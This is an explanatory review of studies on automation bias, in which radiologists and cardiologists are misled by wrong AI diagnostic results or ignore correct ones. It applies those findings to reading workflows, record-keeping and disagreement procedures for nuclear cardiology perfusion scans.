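A physician who has studied a classifier's past mistakes still has to judge from each scan whether the new result is wrong. In experiments with mammograms, chest X-rays and brain scans, readers often failed to recognize incorrect AI results.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the errors caused by automation bias into commission (following incorrect advice) and omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). A physician makes an error of commission if tracer in the gut causes a classifier to flag a defect in a healthy inferior wall and she reports it. She makes an error of omission if the classifier labels a scan normal and she misses a defect that she would have reported without it.

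When the AI raises a false alarm, the reader usually has a specific place to check, but she has none when it misses something. A miss also makes the report harder for her to answer for later. She can explain why a highlighted region persuaded her, but if she never considered a region because nothing drew her to it, she made no decision that she could explain.

### Cancers the software didn't mark

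The clearest evidence on errors of omission comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to interpret 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds.

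The researchers filled the test set with mammograms that the tool had actually got wrong, rather than inventing errors. They used pathology or three years of follow-up to establish the correct diagnosis.

| What the AI did | Cases | Readers' median result without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | 71% of cancers found | 39% |
| Marked a healthy woman's mammogram | 14 | 21% correctly cleared | 39% |

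The tool was right in the other 32 cases, marking 26 cancers and leaving 6 healthy mammograms unmarked. The median reader went from finding 10 of the 14 cancers the tool missed to finding 5 or 6.

Oddly, the false alarms seem to have helped. One reason is that readers already did poorly on these mammograms, with the median reader clearing only 3 of the 14 without AI. Another may be that the alarms were weak. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, so the study provides little evidence about how readers respond to false alarms with high scores.

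One weakness of the study is that every reader used the AI second. If readers had become less willing to recall women by then, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern in the table. The eye-tracking is some evidence against this explanation, since Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team as saying that only false suggestions changed how readers searched.

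When the tool missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). When it raised a false alarm, their fixations shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with AI. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.) Taib and colleagues conclude that readers missed cancers because they searched less. That is probably part of the explanation, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6 percent while detection fell by nearly half. Some readers must have looked at an unmarked cancer and decided that it was nothing.

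The researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding more marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Lowering the threshold would catch more cancers but also add marks, so vendors would need a better model to catch more cancers without adding marks.

### What experience protects against

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues was the forerunner of this study. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms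 that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its physicians only on cases the AI gets right could hardly tell a novice from an expert. Even in the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years in practice, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong.

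These figures don't measure how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice. The AI's suggestions were wrong three times in ten, which is more often than most hospitals would tolerate, and neighboring BI-RADS categories sometimes lead to the same follow-up. The experiment also compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any advice.

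Experience seems to help more with false alarms than with misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked harmless variations in anatomy. When it raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

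The British readers, who were also experienced, handled the AI's false alarms well but its misses badly. This makes sense if much of expertise lies in recognizing harmless lookalikes, which helps a reader reject a false mark but not notice a missing one. But the brain-scan study had only nine readers in all, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### Why readers go along with it

The first proposed mechanism is that people search less. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all of it. Searching less isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at the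 rest of the breast becomes dangerous when the cancer is there. Results were less favorable in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds and raised specificity by 28 percent, but lowered sensitivity by 7 percent.

Readers also differ a lot. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* compared three radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without boxes that software had drawn around suspected abnormalities. All three did better with the boxes when the software was right. On the cases the software missed, two still did slightly better with the boxes, but the third radiologist's score fell from 66.7 to 16.7 percent, a drop that an average of the three would have mostly hidden. That radiologist had accepted 99 percent of the correct boxes, more than either colleague.

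A second proposed mechanism is anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. If a physician sees "6 percent" before the slices, she may start from "normal" and adjust too little. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, provides a rough test of this. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category.

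When the wrong recommendation came before the radiologist's own assessment, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36.1 percent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When it came afterwards, the radiologist abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180, or 33.9 percent. If anchoring on the first answer were the main cause, radiologists who already had an answer of their own should have held on to it more often. (The researchers call the second error "anchoring" too, although the radiologists gave up the answer they had started with.)

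Deference fits these figures better. People defer to a source that they think knows more than they do, whether its opinion comes before or after their own. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists the conditions that make automation bias more likely: heavy workload, complex tasks, time limits and trust in the system. Time pressure matters because a physician who doubts a classifier's result has to reopen the raw views and justify her doubt, which takes longer than accepting the result.

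Dratsch told RSNA that readers who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. Signing a report can have this effect only if the physician expects that someone may ask her about it.

### Whether explanations protect readers

Wiefels and colleagues recommend explanations so that doctors can double-check an AI's logic. They mention heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that the AI used, and feature rankings, which list the inputs (such as heart rate or a stress-test result) that most affected a prediction. They concede that these methods don't make AI fully transparent. They list automation bias among the challenges for AI in medicine, but don't discuss whether a heatmap could make it worse.

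A chest X-ray experiment from 2022 gives reason to worry. Its 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, each read eight X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI assistant. The advice was wrong for about a quarter of the readings. Some of the physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses:

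| Advice | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes made correct advice more helpful but did not detectably protect physicians from wrong advice. The gap between 23.6 and 26.1 percent could easily be chance. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the AI's answer faster, whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no clear effect on how confident they felt or how useful they thought the advice was, so they probably didn't notice the explanation's influence. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that a box is worse than no explanation.

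Pesapane and colleagues did compare readings with and without heatmaps, and their results were much more encouraging. Heatmaps cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice from 36.1 to 17.8 percent when the AI advice came first, and from 33.9 to 17.2 percent when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7 to 20.0 percent in the AI-first readings. The adjusted estimate is more modest, with an odds ratio of 0.56 that implies a drop from 36.1 to about 24 percent.

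Heatmaps might not help this much in practice, for two reasons. The heatmap round always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same mammograms twice and become familiar with the tool. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers changed the AI's recommendation but not its heatmap, the heatmap still showed the evidence for the original answer, and a careful reader could notice the mismatch. When a network makes a real mistake, its heatmap shows the evidence for the wrong answer. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists drew the boxes to fit the advice, even when it was wrong, which is closer to what a misled network would show.

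In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that a heatmap "indicates where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises residents to treat it as a prompt to look again.

Other experiments suggest that explanations help mainly by reducing false alarms. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions averaged 83.8 percent balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with explanations and 79.1 percent without. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers gave an answer, then saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong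 (9.6 among students).

The form of the explanation also matters. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested three kinds of explanation on radiologists judging how far a cancer had spread. One kind let them check individual lesions but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to the stage. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarizes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning from an LLM led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

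In a heart laboratory, a heatmap is useful for abnormal results but of little use for normal ones, because a scan that the AI wrongly classifies as normal may have nothing highlighted. A feature ranking might reveal that the model relied on a wrong input, such as an ejection fraction of 15 percent in a patient whose heart visibly beats well, but it can't show that the prediction is right.

*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* distinguishes explaining an output from letting a clinician verify it. A heatmap explains an output, whereas a cardiologist can verify the outline that software draws around the heart chamber by checking whether it follows the wall. Perfusion software draws such outlines too, and a physician who sees that an outline includes a loop of bowel knows that every score derived from it is suspect.

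### When readers ignore good advice

Readers can also rely too little on AI because of "algorithmic aversion." *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes this aversion as the opposite of automation bias.

The most relevant example comes from heart ultrasound. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks for a severely narrowed aortic valve using the scan's measurements, not the images. Five cardiologists at one American hospital each read 200 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Expert readers had judged 100 of the scans to show severe disease. The software flagged all 100 of these, 18 of the 50 moderate cases, and none of the milder ones.

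A cardiologist who accepted every software result would have found all the severe disease but also raised 18 false alarms. The cardiologists actually found 79.4 percent of it without the software and 83.8 percent with it (p = 0.073), and their average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883 (p = 0.064). Neither improvement was statistically significant. Most of the errors were in patients with a tight valve but a low pressure difference across it, a combination that is easy to misjudge. The cardiologists detected 66.4 percent of these cases without the software and 71.7 percent with it.

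Playford and colleagues blame entrenched reporting habits. This is plausible, but the cardiologists had some reason to doubt the software. They had never used it and couldn't know that it would catch every severe case. The software also labels any estimated probability above 23.5 percent "high". The reference standard was expert opinion based on the same ultrasound scans, so a cardiologist who disagreed with it wasn't necessarily wrong about the patient.

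An additional analysis is more favorable to the software but deserves less weight. After seeing the results, the researchers excluded one cardiologist whose accuracy hadn't improved, and the gain for the other four became statistically significant (p = 0.005). Excluding the reader who did worst tends to make any tool look better. The manufacturer sponsored the study, and three of the five researchers work for it or have received consulting fees from it.

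The cardiologists also finished 24 percent faster with the software, taking 4.5 minutes per scan instead of 6, so they relied on it in some way even though they often rejected its conclusion. A hospital that measured only speed would have considered the software a success.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Since correct advice helps readers and wrong advice harms them, a tool's value depends on how often it is right. Suppose physicians read 80 percent of scans correctly alone, 90 percent with correct advice and 40 percent with wrong advice. (The figures are invented, but they resemble those in the experiments.) If the AI is right for a share p of scans, the physicians' accuracy with AI is

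0.90p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.50p

The physicians' accuracy with AI advice is above 80 percent only if the AI itself is right more than 80 percent of the time. An AI that is right 75 percent of the time would lower their accuracy to 77.5 percent. One that is right 95 percent of the time would raise it to 87.5 percent, still less than the AI achieves alone.

The break-even point is (alone − wrong) ÷ (correct − wrong), where the terms are the physicians' accuracy when reading alone, with wrong advice and with correct advice. If they learned to resist wrong advice and scored 60 percent with it instead of 40, the break-even point would fall to (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 67 percent.

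AI advice can harm diseased patients even when the AI's overall accuracy is high. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have obstructive CAD, and the AI detects 7 of them and correctly clears 88 of the 90 healthy patients. It is right for 95 percent of all patients but only 70 percent of diseased patients. By the same formula, physicians who would detect 80 percent of the disease alone would detect 75 percent with the AI. A hospital should therefore work out the break-even point separately for diseased and healthy patients.

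The calculation becomes more complicated if the reader and the AI err on the same scans. In the example, correct advice fixes half of the physician's errors, which raises her accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. Wrong advice spoils half of her correct readings, which lowers it from 80 to 40. But advice can only fix a reading that would have been wrong, and only spoil one that would have been right. The table compares two extremes for 100 scans, with an AI that is right on 90 of them:

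| Number of scans | Unrelated errors | AI errs only where the physician would err |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician alone wrong | 18 | 10 |
| AI wrong, physician alone right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Readings that the advice fixes | 9 | 5 |
| Readings that the advice spoils | 4 | 0 |
| Correct reports with AI | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong reports that agree with the AI | 6 | 10 |

The number of correct reports and the 80 percent break-even point stay the same however much the errors overlap, because each extra scan that both the physician and the AI get wrong removes one reading that the advice could have fixed and one that it could have spoiled. This holds only if the advice is as likely to fix a wrong reading as to spoil a correct one. If wrong advice spoiled only a quarter of correct readings, the AI would bring the total to 87 with unrelated errors but only 85 with complete overlap.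 Overlap therefore hurts most when physicians are good at resisting bad advice, because it leaves fewer errors that the AI could correct.

Overlap also makes the remaining errors harder to find. The physician and the AI agree in 6 of the 15 wrong reports when their errors are unrelated, and in 10 when their errors overlap completely. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss those 10.

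The difficulty of a scan can also explain errors that seem to be the AI's fault. In the British study, readers cleared only 39 percent of the healthy women whom the tool had flagged, but they cleared even fewer, 21 percent, without it. In the chest X-ray experiment, 8 of 58 physicians recognized a rib fracture when the AI suggested a lung nodule, but only 87 of 161 did so even when the AI identified the fracture. Experiments that attach wrong advice to easy images probably overstate the harm that a real tool would do. Real tools can still do harm, since the cancers that the British readers overlooked were ones the tool had actually missed, and the readers had found most of them without it.

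### What should carry over to heart scans

No published experiment appears to have given readers of perfusion scans deliberately wrong AI advice. The CAD-DL reader study recorded some cases where readers changed their interpretations for the worse, but it used the model's actual output, with no errors added.

The closest evidence comes from *A deep learning-based automated diagnosis system for SPECT myocardial perfusion imaging*, which tested cardiologists who did not specialize in nuclear medicine. They read about 65 percent of scans correctly alone and 80 percent with AI, while the AI alone read about 88 percent correctly. They took 30.5 minutes without AI and 11.8 with it. The published comparison doesn't separate scans the AI got right from those it got wrong, so the 8-point gap between the assisted readers and the AI alone could reflect readers rejecting correct advice, or making their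 own errors on scans where the AI was unsure.

In the study, the AI was most often wrong when it gave a probability of CAD between 20 and 80 percent. It was right only 62 percent of the time in that range, which covered 16 percent of the scans, compared with 94 percent of the time when the probability was below 10 or above 90 percent. For the physicians in the break-even example, advice in the middle range would lower accuracy from 80 to 71 percent. The cardiologists in the study had more to gain, since someone who is right 65 percent of the time alone would break even at 50 percent. A tool could therefore help an occasional reader and hinder a specialist on the same scans.

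In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) had similarly little evidence on ultrasound and labeled every finding borrowed from another kind of imaging as extrapolated. Any prediction about perfusion scans should carry the same label, though some are safer than others.

Slightly wrong scores should have a similar effect in nuclear cardiology. Pesapane and colleagues shifted recommendations by a single category, and physicians score each heart segment on a similar scale, from 0 to 4. A physician who would have scored a segment 2 can easily accept a classifier's suggestion of 1, and a few such changes can move a summed stress score from "mild" to "normal".

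Errors of omission should also carry over to nuclear cardiology, though probably for a different reason. A mammogram is a large image in which a cancer can be tiny, so a reader who searches less may never see it. The left ventricle is small, and a physician looks at all of it on every scan. The hard part is usually deciding whether a dim area is disease or attenuation. A falsely normal AI result could lead her to attribute the dim area to attenuation, or not to check by replaying the raw views.

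Specialists will probably reject many false alarms, because they can compare the highlighted region with the slices, the wall motion and the uncorrected images. Trainees and occasional readers are more likely to be misled, as they were in the brain-scan study.

These physicians already use software scores, but how much that helps is less clear. They have overruled TPD for years when they thought a breast or the diaphragm had caused the deficit, so they should defer to AI less than radiologists using it for the first time. The same habit could also make them ignore a classifier that is right, as the cardiologists in the ultrasound study did. And although they know why TPD goes wrong, they have no such experience with a new network's mistakes.

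Long familiarity with automated results doesn't reliably protect clinicians from accepting wrong ones. Machines have interpreted electrocardiograms for decades, yet *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 percent of cases.

An experiment on perfusion scans would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take past scans with known angiogram results, alter the classifier's probability on some of them, and compare the readings of physicians who saw the probabilities with those of physicians who had no AI. The viewing software could log whether physicians who saw a falsely reassuring score still opened the raw views, so researchers wouldn't need an eye tracker.

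## Arranging the reading so that the physician judges independently

Experienced and inexperienced readers both sometimes follow wrong AI results, so a laboratory has to decide when the physician sees a classifier's output and what she must do first. The laboratory has four main options. The physician can see the AI result from the start, see it after recording her own interpretation (the initial read), or see it only if it differs from hers. The AI can also sort the scans so that some get a full reading and others a lighter one.

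The table uses invented figures to compare the time they take. A physician reads 30 scans a day, needs 6 minutes for each without AI, and needs 2 minutes to compare an AI result with the images.

| Arrangement | Minutes per scan | Hours for 30 scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 3.0 |
| AI from the start | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| AI after the initial read | 8 | 4.0 |
| AI only on disagreement | 6.4 | 3.2 |
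| AI sorts the scans | 5 | 2.5 |

The 4.5-minute figure is based on the assumption that she saves a quarter of her time, as the cardiologists did in the heart ultrasound study. For sorting, she is assumed to spend 3 minutes on each scan that the AI marks as normal, which is 60 percent of them, and 8 minutes on each of the rest. The 6.4-minute figure is based on an assumed 18 percent rate of disagreement between her and the AI. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) reported roughly the same rate for software for stress echocardiograms (ultrasound images of the heart before and during stress). The software and the cardiologists disagreed on 113 of the 625 scans that both classified.

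None of these arrangements makes the physician independent of a denoiser, which has already altered the image by the time she opens it.

### AI from the start

The classifier's probability appears next to the slices as soon as the physician opens the scan. Reading this way is usually faster. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, three readers' average time per chest X-ray fell from 13.4 to 10.6 seconds with AI assistance.

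Better judgment is harder to demonstrate. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested AI whose output radiologists could see throughout the reading. Their consistency with their own earlier readings was about the same with AI (a kappa of 0.584, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) as without it (0.573). Residents gave higher overall suspicion scores with AI, but this had no significant effect on the final categories.

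The typical failure is automation bias, which this arrangement also hides. If the report agrees with the AI, the record doesn't show whether the physician checked every slice or none.

### AI after a locked initial read

In this arrangement, the physician scores the segments and grades the scan before the software reveals the AI result. The software saves her initial read with a timestamp. She can revise her read afterward, but she can't erase the original.

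Reading the images before seeing the AI's advice seems to offer only modest protection when that advice is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, wrong advice misled radiologists almost as often when it came after their own assessment as when it came before. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a study in which physicians also read first. It concludes that the AI supported physicians in finding lung cancer, but it illustrates one case in which a physician found the cancer and then dropped the finding because the software had missed it.

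The better argument for a locked initial read is that it shows what the AI changed. The researchers in the CAD-DL study could count the readings that physicians changed for better or worse only because they had recorded the first answers. A hospital that shows the AI result from the start can't make that count. (An initial read also makes mock jurors more lenient, but that is a reason for the physician to want one, not the patient.)

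The arrangement fails if the physician enters "normal" after ten seconds just to unlock the AI result. Requiring scores for all 17 segments makes this less tempting, although a physician can still type 17 zeros quickly.

### AI only on disagreement

The physician completes her reading of every scan, and the software then shows its result only if it differs from hers, so she spends extra time on only a few scans. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a similar use of AI at two centers to look for important findings that the first reading had missed. The paper cites earlier studies in which radiologists disagreed on only 1 to 3 percent of X-rays when the mix of cases resembled daily practice, so a second reader may have few misses to find.

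Frequent false alarms may lead physicians to stop looking carefully at the scans the AI flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have obstructive CAD. The physician detects 80 of them and the AI detects 85, each correctly clears 90 percent of the patients without it, and their errors are unrelated. The AI will then flag 98 scans that the physician called normal, but only 17 of those patients will have the disease.

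If the software shows nothing when it rejects a scan, the physician may take the blank screen as agreement. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, the software rejected 222 of 854 scans for poor image quality, while cardiologists found only 10 inconclusive. The screen should therefore distinguish "no disagreement" from "not analyzed".

With that safeguard, this is probably the best arrangement for a busy laboratory. The physician still forms her own judgment on every scan, and in the example the arrangement adds about 12 minutes a day, compared with an hour if she reviews every AI result. It does not help with scans that she and the AI both get wrong.

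### AI that sorts the scans

Sorting saves time by concentrating the physician's attention on scans that the AI marks as suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a viewer with a separate list of examinations tagged "normal", which radiologists could read quickly one after another. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. One reason was that the two programs didn't display each other's annotations properly when colleagues met to discuss a case. The researchers had to change their analysis plan because radiologists were choosing the software according to the AI's tag.

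AI can look faster than it is when physicians choose easy cases to read. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* warns that its participants may have used the scores on the worklist to pick easy X-rays.

Typically, the physician misses a defect in a scan that the AI tagged as normal. The physician sees this AI result before reading the scan and then has less time to find out that it is wrong. A laboratory can avoid most of these failures by using the AI only to move urgent scans to the front of the queue and giving every scan a full reading.

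### What the screen shows and what the file keeps

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that readers were less careful when they knew that the AI result would stay on file.

Six radiologists judged whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT after a chest X-ray. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then with results that the researchers had made up, 12 of which were wrong. In one session the researchers said they would keep the AI results in the patient's file, and in another that they would delete them. In the last session they said they would keep them, and the software also drew a box around any suspicious region. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story and hadn't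 noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. The table shows the other five radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results:

| Session | Cancers missed (AI result "normal") | Healthy patients sent for CT (AI result "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

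Keeping the result significantly increased unnecessary CTs (p = 0.03) but not missed cancers (p = 0.13). The effect is small. Five radiologists each read X-rays from eight healthy patients, so the difference between 80.5 and 86.0 percent is about two of the 40 readings. The harm from wrong advice was much larger than the effect of where the advice was stored.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI if a lawyer could later find a record of the disagreement. The radiologists already expected some scrutiny, because they were told in every session that colleagues would compare their performance. A record of only the AI result adds scrutiny of decisions to overrule the AI, since nobody who agreed with it would expect to have to explain why.

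The box significantly reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04), which is odd because the software drew no box on the cancers it missed. The researchers think boxes on other X-rays may have left readers with more energy for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Mark Watts, the founder of an AI company, takes the study as support for deleting AI suggestions that the physician hasn't adopted. He had already advised a 19-hospital system not to store the boxes that software draws on mammograms. Deleting suggestions would protect physicians from an awkward record but destroy the evidence of what they saw. Wiefels and colleagues instead recommend logging whether the physician followed or overrode each result, and the EU's AI Act will require many hospitals to keep logs.

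Two readings out of 40 are a weak reason to destroy evidence. A hospital can keep both the AI result and the physician's initial read, and ask her for a reason whether she changes her answer to match the AI or overrides it. She then can't avoid giving an explanation by switching to the AI's answer. No one has tested whether this would remove the pressure to agree.

### Why a fixed rule for disagreements fails

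The simplest way to settle a disagreement between the AI and the physician is to decide in advance whose reading prevails. Some people favor the AI because, if it is more accurate on average, overruling it seems to lead to more deaths. Others think it seems only fair for the physician's reading to prevail if she has to answer for the report.

In the example of 1,000 patients, the physician and the AI disagree on 191 scans. The AI is right on 98 of them and the physician on 93, so always siding with either one is about as accurate as tossing a coin. The next table compares several rules. The last row assumes that the physician re-examines the 191 scans and gets three-quarters of them right.

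| Rule | Diseased patients missed | Healthy patients called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Physician always wins | 20 | 90 |
| AI always wins | 15 | 90 |
| Abnormal if either result is abnormal | 3 | 171 |
| Abnormal only if both results are abnormal | 32 | 9 |
| Re-examine disagreements | about 10 | about 50 |

A re-examination needs to be right only slightly more than half the time to produce fewer total errors than a rule favoring one side. This is fairly easy to achieve because the physician can consult evidence that the classifier didn't have.

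Calling a scan abnormal if either result is abnormal misses only three patients, but it nearly doubles the number of healthy people who face further tests. In the stress echocardiogram study, the same rule would have raised the share of patients diagnosed with CAD from 17.9 to 22.1 percent. Hospitals can end up following this rule without choosing it, because if every disagreement leads to another test, so does every false alarm the physician and the AI disagree on. When the researchers asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if AI contradicted them, the most common answer was to order more investigations.

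A fixed rule for settling disagreements, whether it favors the AI or the physician, also fails to provide accountability, because it doesn't explain why this patient's front wall is abnormal.

### A procedure for disagreements

The physician should start with the raw data, since technical faults are common and quick to find. She replays the raw views to look for movement and tracer in the gut, compares the images with and without attenuation correction, and checks that any CT lines up with the heart. She also checks the software's outline of the left ventricle. In *Diagnostic safety of a machine learning-based automatic patient selection algorithm* (Eisenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2021), an experienced technologist had to correct these outlines in 14 percent of patients. If the outline is wrong, the laboratory should correct it and run the classifier again before anyone debates the result.

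Next she compares the scan with the stress electrocardiogram (ECG), the patient's symptoms and any earlier scans. She needs to know which of these the AI has already used. The model that Eisenberg and colleagues tested combines 17 image measurements with 12 from the stress test and 17 facts about the patient, and ECG changes strongly influence its score. If such a model gives a high score and the ECG is abnormal, the ECG probably contributed to the score, so treating it as independent confirmation would count the same evidence twice. If the classifier used only polar maps, the ECG is new information.

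Some disagreements between the physician and the AI deserve a second opinion, but six second opinions a day would be too many for most laboratories. The hospital could reserve them for two situations. In the first, the AI result is strongly abnormal, and the physician wants to report a normal scan but can't find a technical reason for the result. In the second, she recorded an abnormal initial read and now wants to withdraw it because the AI result is normal. In either situation, she could send a sick patient home. The second physician should read the scan before learning what either the AI or the first physician concluded.

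A second opinion won't always settle the matter. In *Nuclear medicine technologists are able to accurately determine when a myocardial perfusion* (Trägårdh, Johansson and colleagues, 2012), two physicians disagreed on whether 10 of 121 patients needed a rest scan. A third physician sided with each of them five times. When careful readers disagree like this, the honest report is "equivocal", with a suggested test that might resolve it.

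Finally, the physician gives a reason for her choice that another physician can check against the scan, such as "Inferior defect unchanged at rest, normal thickening, absent after attenuation correction," rather than writing only "AI result considered."

The cardiologists in the British survey said they would need to be 65 to 69 percent confident in their own diagnosis, on average, to take no action when AI contradicted it. When the AI had missed disease that they had diagnosed, those who trusted AI more required about 8 percentage points more confidence for each step on a five-point scale of trust. A written procedure makes the outcome depend less on how much a particular physician trusts AI.

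### Canceling the rest scan while the patient waits

These arrangements assume that the physician has time to look before anything irreversible happens. That is difficult when AI decides whether to skip the rest scan, because the patient is waiting in the laboratory and the physician may be busy elsewhere.

*Stress Myocardial Perfusion Imaging in the Emergency Department* reports that up to 60 to 70 percent of properly ordered scans have normal stress images, and that skipping the rest scan shortens the test from three to five hours to 90 minutes. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that only 3 percent of North American studies were stress-only, partly because physicians weren't free to check the stress images in time.

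Their algorithm is meant to make the decision before a physician looks. They developed it on 2,079 patients from nine centers, all of whom had undergone angiography, and 63 percent of whom had obstructive CAD. They trained the model on nine-tenths of the patients and tested it on the other tenth, repeating this until every patient had been in a test group. Patients with a score below the cutoff would skip the rest scan. In the table, a positive result means that the patient goes on to a rest scan:

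| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original readers | 87% | 40% |
| TPD, cutoff 1% | 87% | 45% |
| AI, cutoff 0.38 | 90% | 48% |
| AI, cutoff 0.29 | 95% | 31% |
| AI, cutoff 0.16 | 99% | 7% |

The researchers chose their proposed cutoff of 0.29 to give a sensitivity of 95 percent, so that figure is not a finding. They found that about seven in ten healthy patients would still have a rest scan at this cutoff. At 0.38 the AI did better than the readers on both measures, which is stronger evidence that the model is good.

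About a quarter of ordinary patients are estimated to have obstructive CAD. Among 1,000 ordinary patients, the algorithm would cancel about 245 rest scans, and about 12 of the patients whose scans were cancelled would have the disease. These figures assume that the algorithm performs equally well on patients who were not sent for angiography, which verification bias makes doubtful.

The algorithm's most worrying misses were among the 539 patients with high-risk disease, such as a narrowed left main artery. It would have canceled the rest scan for 22 of them. Readers who reviewed the stress images of those 22 considered 14 normal, so a physician checking every scan on the spot might have caught about eight.

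An earlier study by Hu and coworkers followed 20,414 patients for 4.7 years, according to *Multimodality imaging*, a report on a 2019 cardiology congress. Their algorithm selected 60 percent for cancellation, the same share as had normal scans by visual reading. The rate of deaths, heart attacks and other adverse events was 1.5 percent a year among patients selected by the algorithm, compared with 2.1 percent among those selected by eye.

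Both studies were retrospective, and nearly all the patients had had a rest scan. They show that AI can identify low-risk patients, but not how well physicians report when the rest scan has been skipped because of an algorithm's result. Eisenberg and colleagues call for a prospective study in unselected patients.

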